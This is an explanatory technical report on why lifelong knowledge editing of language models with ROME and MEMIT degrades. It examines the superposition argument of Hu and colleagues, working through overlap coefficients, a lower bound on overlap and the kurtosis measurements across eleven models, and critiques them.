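# Knowledge in Superposition: why lifelong knowledge editing of language models fails

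## How a fact is edited, and what happens after many edits

Knowledge editing changes a trained language model's output about a particular fact without retraining the model. A model learns facts from its training text, and some of them are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a handful of facts is far too expensive, so researchers have built methods that directly rewrite a small part of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training).

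The best-known of these methods, ROME and MEMIT, belong to a family called locate-then-edit. They pick the layers where a fact seems to be stored and change a matrix there. Both do very well on a single edit. But keeping a model current requires lifelong or sequential editing, where the same model is edited repeatedly for as long as it is in use, and both methods break down when used this way, often within a few hundred edits. One proposed explanation is that a model stores more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so writing one fact disturbs others. Judging this explanation requires knowing what an edit does to the weights.

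### A layer as a key-value store

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. Leaving out minor terms, the feed-forward part computes

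FFN(x) = W_proj σ(W_fc x)

where x is the token's vector, W_fc is a matrix that expands it, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and W_proj is a second matrix that brings the result back to the original width.

These feed-forward parts hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that these layers work as a memory. In their account, each neuron has a key, which detects a pattern in the text, and a value, which the layer adds to its output when the pattern appears. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, collected the training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the top layer responded to passages about television shows.

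ROME uses a related but different definition of keys and values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole vector σ(W_fc x) as one key, k, and the output W_proj k as its value. W_proj is then a lookup table in which all the entries share the same weights. The rest of this report uses "key" and "value" in this second sense.

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a subject (Space Needle), a relation (is located in) and an object (Seattle). On their account, at the last token of the subject's name, feed-forward parts in the middle layers receive a key that encodes the subject and return a value that contains the model's stored information about it. Attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "Seattle".

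The evidence comes from causal tracing. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) three times on each of 1,000 factual statements: once normally, once with random noise added to the subject's vectors, and once with the same noise but with a single internal vector restored to its value from the normal run. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. This is decent evidence that the fact passes through this spot, but weaker evidence that this is the best place to rewrite it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between locating facts and editing them.

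### The two steps of a ROME edit

Suppose we want to edit a model so that it outputs Paris as the location of the Space Needle. ROME first computes a key for the subject, "Space Needle". It runs the name through the model 50 times, each time after a different short random prefix, and averages the keys at the name's last token.

ROME first searches for the new value, a vector v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the layer's normal output at that token. It holds the weights fixed and finds v by gradient descent (many small adjustments, each lowering an error). The error has two terms. The first is the negative log-probability of "Paris". The second penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the tower's location but not what kind of thing the model takes it to be.

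Step two is to rewrite the matrix so that the key k returns v. Many matrices would do this, and ROME picks the one that solves

minimise ‖W′K − V‖ subject to W′k = v

The columns of K are the keys already in use and the columns of V are their values. ROME assumes that training has already made W the best fit to them, so the problem amounts to changing the outputs for known keys as little as possible, on condition that the new key returns exactly the new value. The solution is

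W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W and W′ are the matrix W_proj before and after the edit.
- v − Wk is the residual, written δ: the gap between the value the edit wants and the value the matrix currently gives.
- C = KKᵀ is the key covariance matrix, which records how heavily the known keys use each direction. Nobody has a list of a model's keys, so ROME estimates C once from a sample of Wikipedia text.
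- Λ is the residual divided by a single number. That number makes the sum come out right: multiply W′ by k and it cancels, leaving Wk + δ, which is v.

The factor C⁻¹ makes the edit smaller along directions that known keys use heavily. Suppose keys have only two entries, known keys use the first direction a hundred times as heavily as the second, and the new key is (1, 1). ROME then puts nearly the whole change on the second direction, so the key (1, 0) picks up about 1% of the residual and the key (0, 1) picks up about 99%. This is the best compromise on average, but it gives very little protection to a rarely used key that lies along a lightly used direction.

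To test edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, each with a false statement to write into a model, rephrasings of it, and prompts about neighbouring subjects that the edit should not affect. In a test of 7,500 single edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false object more probable than the true one almost every time, and 96.4% of the time on rephrased prompts. For neighbouring subjects, the true object was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. These results are excellent, but each edit was tested on its own, and Meng and colleagues offered ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them.

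### MEMIT: many edits at once

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, does batch editing: it solves for many edits together in one update. It drops the exact constraint. Old and new keys go into one least-squares problem, which adds up the squared errors on both, and the solution is

W′ = W + RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the new keys, R holds their residuals, and C₀ is the average key covariance times a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old associations count against the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of one objective, preserving old outputs while memorising new ones, with a hard constraint in ROME and a soft penalty in MEMIT. For a single edit to a single layer the kinship is very close. A little algebra shows that, given the same C, MEMIT's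 update points in exactly the same direction as ROME's and is only somewhat shorter, so it writes most of the residual and not all of it.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it edits layers 3 to 8. It assigns a sixth of the gap to layer 3, a fifth of what remains to layer 4, and so on up to layer 8, which gets the rest.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits in one batch, GPT-J gave the new object a higher probability than the original one in 98.9% of cases. For neighbouring subjects, it still gave the true object the higher probability in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME, which had to make the same edits one after another, scored about 50%, or chance level, on the edits, their rephrasings and the neighbouring subjects. Its scores were good up to 10 edits and began to fall at 32.

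### What goes wrong in lifelong editing

MEMIT made its 10,000 edits in one batch, but real corrections arrive over months, and each has to start from the matrix as the previous edit left it. MEMIT fails under these conditions too. The model loses earlier edits and facts that were never edited, and eventually it loses general abilities such as arithmetic and reading comprehension.

*O-Edit* (Cai and Cao, 2024) measured this on Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using CounterFact. In the table, reliability is the share of all edits so far for which the final model gives the new answer, so it falls when later edits overwrite earlier ones. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which the final model still agrees with the unedited one.

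| Edits | ROME reliability | ROME locality | MEMIT reliability | MEMIT locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 1,500 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

These are 2024 results for the plain methods, and some later methods hold up for many more edits. The exact figures also deserve some caution, because ROME and MEMIT have identical scores at 1,000 edits, and MEMIT's scores at 500 edits are the same on Mistral-7B as on Llama3-8B, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence. But the overall decline is not in doubt, because other teams also find it. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a slow phase of forgetting in GPT-J that lasts much longer under MEMIT than under ROME, and finds MEMIT less prone to sudden collapse from a single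 bad edit.

The symptoms do not always appear together. After 1,000 edits to Llama3-8B with ROME, reliability was still 0.75 but locality had fallen to 0.02. The model mostly gave the new answers, but nearly all its answers to unrelated questions had changed. In Cai and Cao's tests of commonsense reasoning, word prediction, question answering and school mathematics, edited models kept their general ability at first and then lost it. MEMIT did little harm up to about 200 edits, but past 1,000 the scores dropped towards zero, or towards the 20% expected from guessing on the multiple-choice questions.

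In *WilKE*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) made 1,024 ROME edits in a row, and the edited layer's matrix grew to hundreds of times its original size. Most edits added a little, but a few added an enormous amount at once, even when made first on an unedited model. One of these changed the location of Paris to Antarctica, and another changed the maker of the iPhone to Boeing. ROME always edits the same layer (17 in GPT-2 XL, 5 in GPT-J), whereas causal tracing on GPT-2 XL suggested that the model draws these facts from its first five layers. The researchers concluded that ROME edits the wrong layer, and proposed WilKE, which chooses a layer for each fact.

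This helped, but scores were still low after 1,024 edits. WilKE's combined score (out of 100) was 19.3 on GPT-2 XL, against 13.2 for the best rival, and 14.6 on GPT-J, against 8.7. When the team removed the explosive edits and ran ROME again, the slow growth continued. They suggested in passing that editing might be disrupting something called superposition.

### More features than dimensions

A network represents a feature, some property of its input, as a direction in the space of its vectors. Three dimensions have room for only three mutually perpendicular directions, so three features can each have their own axis, and reading one is unaffected by the other two. Six features cannot each have their own axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word superposition for a network representing more features than it has dimensions. One arrangement it describes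 is an octahedron, with two features on each axis pointing in opposite directions. When one feature in a pair is active at strength 1, its partner reads −1, and a nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes this error. The arrangement fails when both features in a pair are active at once, because they cancel.

In other arrangements, the errors do not fully cancel. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes five features in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. If two neighbours are active at strength 1, reading off either one returns 1.31 instead of 1. Sharing dimensions therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, so that few are active at once. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, features that were always active either got their own dimension or were not represented at all, and sharing appeared as features became sparser. Sharing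 is also much easier in large spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

This may not carry over to language models. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what generalises from their toy networks to real ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also counts features as superposed only if both their directions overlap and a decoder can still read each feature back.

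The keys for different facts probably have to overlap. Keys in the model that Geva and colleagues studied have 4,096 entries, so at most 4,096 of them could be mutually perpendicular, and CounterFact alone has 20,391 subjects. A model can tolerate this overlap when it only retrieves facts, because it uses few of them at a time. But an edit permanently changes the matrix, which affects the output for every key that overlaps with the edited one.

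*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024), by Chenhui Hu, Pengfei Cao, Yubo Chen, Kang Liu and Jun Zhao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, turned this into a general claim. In their earlier work on WilKE, the team had attributed the problem to the choice of layer. In the new paper, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, they argued that superposition is the "fundamental reason" lifelong editing fails, and that without it an editor could change one fact after another without affecting anything else.

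## How each edit disturbs other facts

In lifelong editing, the changes that each edit makes to overlapping keys pile up. Hu and colleagues worked out what the total comes to.

### Adding up the edits

Call the matrix before any editing W₀ and the matrix after n edits Wₙ. Edit i has a key kᵢ, a target value vᵢ and a residual δᵢ = vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ. This residual depends on the earlier edits, because they have already changed the matrix. Every edit adds one ROME update, so

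Wₙ = W₀ + Σᵢ δᵢ (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

C is the same in every term, because ROME never updates it.

Now multiply both sides by the key of some other fact, kⱼ. The first term becomes W₀kⱼ, the fact's original value. In each of the other terms, (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkⱼ is a single number, which leaves

Wₙkⱼ − W₀kⱼ = Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ, with p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

This sum is the interference with fact j. The overlap coefficient p is the fraction of edit i's residual that is added to key j's value. If p is 0.1, a tenth of the change meant for one subject is also applied to the other. The coefficient can be negative or exceed 1.

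The sum is shorter for a fact that is itself one of the edits. When ROME makes edit j, it sets the value for kⱼ to exactly vⱼ, which wipes out any interference up to that point. Only later edits count:

Wₙkⱼ − vⱼ = Σ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ, over the edits i = j + 1, …, n

In a sequence of 1,000 edits, the first therefore receives interference from 999 later edits and the last receives none. On average, the oldest edits should degrade most.

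The formula is exact for repeated ROME edits to one layer. But it describes the value the layer returns, not the model's final answer, which may stay the same when the value changes slightly.

### Overlap after whitening

Without the C⁻¹ in the middle, p would be an ordinary dot product divided by the squared length of kᵢ. Hu and colleagues deal with C⁻¹ by splitting it into two equal factors and attaching one to each key. Writing uᵢ for C^(−1/2)kᵢ,

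p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = uᵢ·uⱼ / ‖uᵢ‖²

Multiplying by C^(−1/2) is called whitening. After this linear change of coordinates, the keys' coordinates are uncorrelated and the keys have equal spread in every direction, because their new covariance is C^(−1/2) C C^(−1/2), which is the identity matrix. So p is a normalised dot product between whitened keys, and it is zero exactly when they are perpendicular.

Whitening can change angles a lot. In the earlier example, known keys use the first direction a hundred times as heavily as the second. Whitening shrinks the first coordinate tenfold relative to the second, so the key (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1). Its angle to the first axis grows from 45 to 84 degrees, and its angle to the second falls from 45 to 6. This is why an edit to (1, 1) barely affects (1, 0) but almost fully overwrites (0, 1). The raw angle between two keys is therefore a poor guide to whether their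 facts will interfere.

The coefficient is not symmetric, because the formula divides by the length of the edited key only. In the smallest GPT-2 model, Hu and colleagues found that p is 0.94 from "Mac OS X 10.1" to "Windows 8.1" and 0.82 in the other direction. The cosine of the angle between the whitened keys is the square root of the product of the two coefficients, which is about 0.88 here.

### Two facts in two dimensions

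For example, suppose W starts at (0, 0), values are single numbers, and C is the identity matrix, so whitening changes nothing. Fact A has key (1, 0) and target 1, and fact B has key (0.6, 0.8) and target −1. Both keys have length 1, and their overlap is 0.6.

Editing A gives W = (1, 0). The matrix now returns 1 for A, but it also returns 0.6 for B, which used to be 0. B's residual is therefore −1.6 and not −1, so interference from the edit to A has made the edit to B larger. Editing B then gives

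W = (1, 0) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.04, −1.28)

B returns −1, as it should. But A has dropped from 1 to 0.04, so a single later edit has almost erased it.

This loss was avoidable, because the matrix W = (1, −2) stores both facts exactly. It returns 1 for A and 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 for B. ROME did not find this matrix because C gave A's key no extra weight. If we add A's key to C with a weight of 99 before editing B, the overlap from B to A falls from 0.6 to 0.009, and A keeps a value of 0.985. As the weight grows, the edited matrix approaches (1, −2).

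The same idea works for any number of edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a sequential update that adds each new key to a running total alongside C. It proves that the matrix after each edit is identical to the one you would get by solving for all the edits so far at once. The main version uses MEMIT's soft penalty. The guarantee requires the keys and targets to stay fixed, so it can fail when edits to one layer change the keys of the next.

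Repeating the edits in turn also works. In whitened coordinates, ROME's rule is the Kaczmarz method, an old way of solving a system of linear equations by satisfying one equation at a time. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analyse forgetting in learners of this kind and show that alternating between two compatible tasks converges to a solution of both. In the example, each further edit cuts W's distance from (1, −2) by 40%, so after ten edits alternating between A and B, W is within about 0.02 of that point.

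A lifelong editor, however, usually makes each edit only once. Evron and colleagues also show that a learner can forget almost everything after a single pass through a sequence of tasks, even when one set of weights could satisfy them all. These sequences are worst cases, constructed so that neighbouring tasks are similar but most tasks are nearly perpendicular to the final one.

### Orthogonal keys and independent keys

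Hu and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from the formula, that whether superposition exists is "equivalent to whether lossless knowledge editing can be achieved". One direction of this equivalence is clearly right, because if p is zero for every pair of keys, every term in the sum is zero and no edit disturbs anything else.

The converse is roughly right for ROME's own rule. With particular targets, the terms could cancel even when the overlaps are not zero, but nobody can rely on this. Evron and colleagues prove a result close to Hu and colleagues' claim. A learner that fits two compatible tasks one after the other is guaranteed not to forget the first, whatever the targets, only if every angle between the tasks is 0 or 90 degrees.

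I think the two-fact example shows that the equivalence doesn't hold for editing in general. The keys of A and B overlap heavily, but a lossless solution exists. ROME still damages A, even though two facts in two dimensions involve no superposition in the usual sense. Superposition, which means having more features than dimensions, forces some overlap, but keys can also overlap without it.

Storing several edits exactly requires their keys to be linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* makes this condition explicit in EMMET, a version of ROME that edits many facts together and still requires each key to return exactly its target. EMMET inverts a matrix built from the edited keys, which is possible as long as those keys are independent. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so one layer could in principle store up to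 6,400 edits exactly.

In practice the keys also need to be well separated. The EMMET paper reports that the matrix was often close to non-invertible, so 0.1 was added to its diagonal, which makes the calculation stable but the storage inexact. If B's key in the example were (0.99, 0.14), almost parallel to A's, the joint solution would be about (1, −14). Joint editing would still store both facts exactly despite the overlap, but the large second weight would badly disturb any other key with a component in that direction.

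### How fast interference grows

Hu and colleagues also write that with superposition the interference will "accumulate linearly and eventually tend toward infinity". This does not follow from the formula, because a sum of n terms grows in proportion to n only if the terms mostly point the same way. If their directions are random, they partly cancel, and the sum grows like the square root of n.

Suppose each of 10,000 edits adds 1% of a typical residual to some other fact's value. If all the additions point in the same direction, they total 100 typical residuals, which would certainly destroy the fact. If their directions are random, they total only about one, which may or may not be enough to destroy it.

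Interference cannot grow without limit if one matrix could satisfy all the targets. Evron and colleagues prove that, in this case, each new edit leaves the current matrix no further from that solution than before (measured after whitening). The proof assumes fixed targets, but ROME computes each target value on the current model, so damage from earlier edits can change later targets and make later residuals larger. The joint solution may also be very far from the current matrix when some keys are nearly parallel.

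The little direct evidence on the direction of successive edits suggests that they don't cancel as random changes would. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) examines a sequence of edits to models that handle both images and text. Early edits changed a varied set of coordinates, while later ones kept changing the same small set. The changes were mostly positively correlated, especially late in the sequence, so they built up instead of cancelling. This suggests that the square-root estimate is optimistic, but these were not ROME edits to an ordinary language model, so I would not infer a growth rate for ROME from this result.

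Liu and colleagues prove that, for methods that ignore past edits, the size of the weight matrix grows at most linearly with the number of edits, though it could grow more slowly. The proof assumes that keys and residuals stay bounded. Hu and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME until it forgot a set of unrelated facts, and its confidence in the correct answers fell progressively. Accumulating interference would produce this pattern, but they did not measure interference directly, and the fall in confidence doesn't show whether interference grows linearly or more slowly. Linear growth seems plausible to me but unproven.

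### What no update rule can avoid

Joint editing protects the facts the editor knows about. A model uses far more keys than those facts involve, and a counting argument shows that editing must disturb some of them. The argument is not in Hu and colleagues' paper, but it is short enough for readers to check.

Suppose C = KKᵀ comes from N keys with d entries each, and write hᵢ for kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ, the squared length of key i after whitening. Square the overlap of key i with each of the N keys, itself included, and add up:

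Σⱼ p(kᵢ, kⱼ)² = kᵢᵀC⁻¹ (Σⱼ kⱼkⱼᵀ) C⁻¹kᵢ / hᵢ² = hᵢ / hᵢ² = 1/hᵢ

The middle step works because the sum in brackets is C, which cancels one of the C⁻¹ factors. The hᵢ add up to the trace of C⁻¹C, which is d, so their average is d/N. Key i's overlap with itself contributes 1 to the sum of squares, and its overlaps with other keys contribute the remaining 1/hᵢ − 1.

If N equals d, every hᵢ is 1 and an edit does not disturb other keys, whatever the raw angles between them. In the two-fact example, computing C from the keys of A and B instead of setting it to the identity would have made their overlap exactly zero. A version of Hu and colleagues' claim therefore holds. When C is computed from exactly the keys that matter, and there are at least as many of them as dimensions, ROME's rule is lossless only if there are no more keys than dimensions.

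When N is far above d, a typical key's squared overlaps add up to about N/d. Their average over N keys is about 1/d, so the root-mean-square overlap is about 1/√d. This is a floor, because unequal hᵢ raise the average over all pairs. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 entries, so the floor is about 0.008. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys, only about six times that dimension, and the exact floor for a sample of this size is 0.007.

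The floor is related to a known theorem. *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) states that for N vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, with N at least d, the squared overlaps over all pairs add up to at least N²/d. *Continuous Welch bounds with Applications* (2021) traces this bound to a 1974 paper by L. Welch and describes its use as a lower limit on root-mean-square overlap.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any change to the matrix that adds δ to the value for key i must cause squared changes across the N keys that sum to at least ‖δ‖²/hᵢ, and ROME's update achieves exactly that minimum. An update that shields earlier edits can only move the disturbance onto keys it does not shield, and this usually increases the total. In the example, suppose an unedited fact has the key (0, 1) and an original value of 0. Its value becomes −1.28 after the two plain ROME edits and −2 under the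 joint solution.

The floor on overlap is an average over ordinary text, because the keys behind C come from every token in a sample of Wikipedia. It does not force any particular facts to overlap, and a few hundred subjects could easily have mutually perpendicular keys in 16,384 dimensions. The same average could also come from many tiny overlaps or a few very large ones. If every overlap were exactly 0.008, 1,000 edits of similar size would add about a quarter of a residual to another fact's value if their directions were random, and about eight residuals if they were all aligned.

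The closest published argument is in Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which assumes that keys overlap by about 1/√d. Guo notes that protecting n − 1 other facts imposes n − 1 constraints on an update with only d − 1 degrees of freedom left per row. A perfectly local edit is therefore impossible in general when there are more facts than dimensions. Guo estimates that Llama-2 7B can take about 13 ROME edits before the disturbance exceeds a set tolerance, and reports that the model's retention of other facts fell from 91% after 10 edits to 84% after 15.

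I would put little weight on the figure of 13. Guo chose the tolerance to match the point where retention measurably drops, so some of the agreement follows from that choice. The estimate also adds up the disturbances as if they were all aligned, but in the proof their variance grows in proportion to the number of edits, which implies square-root growth. The same constants would then give about 85 edits.

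## How much facts overlap in eleven models

Hu and colleagues measured the overlap between particular pairs of facts, which the 1/√d floor doesn't determine, in eleven models: GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large; Pythia with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters; Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion; GPT-J; Llama 3 8B; and Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers randomly picked 128 CounterFact facts that all the models complete correctly. For each fact, they recorded the key at the last token of the subject in every layer. In "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French", for example, they read the key at "Darrieux". They estimated C from Wikipedia text, as ROME does, and calculated the overlap coefficient p for every pair of facts in both directions. This gives a 128 by 128 matrix for each layer, with 16,256 off-diagonal entries that compare different facts. They also tried smaller samples, starting from 16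 facts, and the shape of the distribution settled before they reached 128.

### Most pairs are nearly perpendicular

Every layer of every model had non-zero overlaps between facts, and Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is universal. Non-zero overlaps alone are weak evidence for this, because even random directions are almost never exactly perpendicular, so the size of the overlaps matters more.

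The overlaps form a sharp peak at zero with heavy tails, meaning that most pairs are nearly perpendicular but a few overlap far more than they would under a bell curve with the same spread. Hu and colleagues interpret the peak as a sign that models store facts in perpendicular directions when they have room and in nearly perpendicular ones when they don't. They also calculated the angles between keys in the last layer of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Most angles were close to 90 degrees after whitening, but not before.

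Whitening alone probably produces much of this effect. By the counting argument in the previous section, keys drawn from the same text as C typically overlap by roughly 1/√d after whitening, however the model arranges its facts. In models of this size, that puts a typical angle within about half a degree of 90 degrees. We would therefore expect this peak for keys from any text, factual or not. The heavy tails are more informative, because random directions would not produce them.

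### The pairs with an overlap of 1

Some of the largest overlaps are strange. Hu and colleagues list the top 20 for layer 0, the first layer, of four models. In GPT-J, the first 14 entries are seven pairs, each listed in both directions with an overlap of 1.00, and the next value is 0.13. One of the seven pairs is Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Another is Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, both native speakers of Russian.

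Hu and colleagues think this happens because these facts are closely related and the model binds them together. They predict that editing this layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's, but they do not report testing this.

There is a simpler explanation: the names in each pair end in the same way. The other five pairs are:

- Afghanistan and the Kingdom of Afghanistan
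- Croatia and the Independent State of Croatia
- Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud
- Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov and Nikolay Nekrasov
- the University of Washington and itself, because the sample includes two prompts about it

The last token of a name may be only part of a word. *SUIT* (2025), a paper on another editing method, gives the example of "rome" in "Chrome". If two names end in the same token, GPT-J's first feed-forward layer cannot distinguish them.

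This follows from GPT-J's unusual design. Instead of applying attention first, as GPT-2 does, GPT-J applies attention and the feed-forward part in parallel to the same input. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, describe the layer as

x + Attn(LN(x)) + FF(LN(x))

where LN is a step that rescales the vector. In layer 0, x is the embedding of the current token, a fixed vector that the model learned for that token. It contains nothing about the token's position either. GPT-J uses rotary position embeddings, which, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains, work inside attention and add no position vector to the input. A given token therefore produces exactly the same key in layer 0 wherever it appears.

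The numbers also point to identical keys. If p is 1 in both directions, uᵢ·uⱼ equals both ‖uᵢ‖² and ‖uⱼ‖², so

‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² = ‖uᵢ‖² + ‖uⱼ‖² − 2uᵢ·uⱼ = 0

The two whitened keys are the same, up to rounding, and so are the raw keys.

The claim that the names share a final token is an inference. It is safe for Afghanistan, Croatia and Washington, where the whole last word is the same. The model card, *GPT-J 6B*, lists the same tokenizer as GPT-2. This tokenizer separates digits from punctuation, so "8.1" and "10.1" should both end in the token "1". The inference is less certain for the surnames, because the tokenizer could split them in several ways.

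Comparing GPT-J with GPT-2 helps distinguish between the two explanations. The table shows overlaps in layer 0, from the edited subject to the affected one. Where a pair is missing from a model's top 20, the table gives the upper limit this implies for its overlap.

| Pair | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayakovsky → Bukovsky | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
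| Mac OS X 10.1 → Windows 8.1 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Internet Explorer 5 → Internet Explorer 6 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.50 | at most 0.07 |
| Windows 2000 → Windows Server 2012 | 0.71 | 0.59 | at most 0.35 | at most 0.07 |
| 20th largest overlap | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

Internet Explorer 5 and 6 are very closely related subjects, but they end in different tokens and barely overlap in GPT-J, while two operating systems from rival companies overlap fully. The shared-token explanation predicts both results, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-J's first layer binds related facts together.

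In GPT-2, attention and position vectors make the keys for a shared token slightly different, so most of these overlaps are slightly below 1. They also add information about the rest of the name, which may be why the two versions of Internet Explorer overlap in GPT-2. The overlap for the University of Washington pair is exactly 1.00 in all four models. Both prompts begin with the name, and a token receives information only from the tokens before it, so the two keys must be identical in every layer.

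If the shared-token explanation is right, editing Windows 8.1 in GPT-J's layer 0 would do far more damage than Hu and colleagues suggest, because it would change the layer's output wherever the token "1" appears, including in text unrelated to software. But editing methods rarely change this layer. ROME and MEMIT both edit later layers of GPT-J, where attention has already added information about the rest of the name. The overlaps of 1.00 between different subjects are therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary edit would disturb.

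Shared tokens can't explain every large overlap, either. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the similarity of whitened keys in LLaMA-2 and found unintended overlaps between different people, such as Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, whose names end differently. Both men are famous basketball players, so related subjects may well overlap in this model, though Yan and colleagues call the pair unrelated.

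The same experiments show that some overlap is useful, because an edit to "Slovenia" can carry over to "Republic of Slovenia" only if their keys overlap. An editing method therefore needs large overlaps between different names for one subject and small overlaps between different subjects. However, rephrasing a subject or shuffling its tokens generally cut the similarity with the original key from 1 to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Adding a long unrelated passage left the similarity between 0.2 and 0.9.

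### What kurtosis measures

To compare models and layers, Hu and colleagues summarize each distribution of overlaps by its kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and overlaps between random directions in a space with many dimensions have a kurtosis very close to 3.

Hu and colleagues treat higher kurtosis as a sign of weaker superposition. By this measure, superposition tends to weaken as models grow within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families (eight models in all). It is stronger in later layers, and stronger in Llama 2 than in the smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models. They suggest that early layers process syntactic features, which are active often and so share fewer dimensions, while later layers process rarer features related to meaning.

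But kurtosis is a poor measure of interference. If every overlap doubled, the same edits would cause twice as much interference, but kurtosis would stay the same because the fourth powers and the squared variance would both grow sixteenfold. Kurtosis also reveals little about the peak at zero. Westfall (2014) argues in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P* that its only unambiguous interpretation is how extreme the tails are.

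Suppose 14 of the 16,256 overlaps are exactly 1, as in GPT-J's first layer, and the rest follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.008. The kurtosis is then about 1,000. Without those 14 entries it would be 3, so less than 0.1% of the overlaps account for nearly all of the kurtosis. Halving the 14 large overlaps and leaving the others unchanged can only reduce interference, but it also lowers the kurtosis to about 700, which Hu and colleagues would read as stronger superposition.

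This could explain the trend across layers. In early layers, keys depend heavily on the last token, so names with the same ending produce a few extreme overlaps. As attention adds more context, these keys become less similar and kurtosis falls, even if the typical overlap stays the same or shrinks. This explanation is speculative, but Hu and colleagues could settle it by calculating the root-mean-square overlap in each layer from the matrices they already have.

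The individual overlaps are better evidence that overlap shrinks as models grow. Across the three GPT-2 models, from smallest to largest, the 20th largest overlap in layer 0 falls from 0.61 to 0.53 to 0.35. The drop to 0.07 in GPT-J is harder to interpret, because GPT-J's parallel design removes the context that makes related subjects overlap.

### Overlap and model width

More recent work also finds less overlap in wider models, using measures that do change when every overlap doubles. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. A language model has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, which it uses to score how likely that token is to come next. The researchers scaled these vectors to length 1 and found that the mean squared overlap between them falls roughly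 in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width.

The typical overlap therefore falls as 1/√m, the same rate as the floor in the previous section. A model must be four times as wide to halve the overlap.

The average also hides differences between common and rare features. In small networks that the same researchers trained to reconstruct artificial data, frequent features overlapped almost as little as theoretically possible, while rarer features overlapped more. If facts behave the same way, obscure ones may be more exposed to interference than the average suggests. However, the output vectors in the language models are not the keys that editors use, and the researchers did not whiten them, so this result supports the direction of Hu and colleagues' trend but not a specific amount of interference.

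*Everyone Was Right* (2026) reports a similar result. In networks trained on an artificial language, two measures of overlap fall as the hidden layer gets wider.

### The editing experiment

None of these measurements involves editing a model. The paper's only editing experiment was the series of ROME edits to GPT-J described earlier, which gradually erased a set of unrelated test facts.

That result doesn't show that overlap determines which facts the model loses. To test this, the researchers could have calculated the interference their formula predicts for each test fact and checked whether confidence fell most for the facts with the highest predictions. If confidence had fallen at about the same rate for all the test facts, whatever their overlap, general damage to the model would have been a better explanation. The researchers also edited only one of the eleven models, so the experiment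 can't show whether models with less overlap can take more edits before failing.

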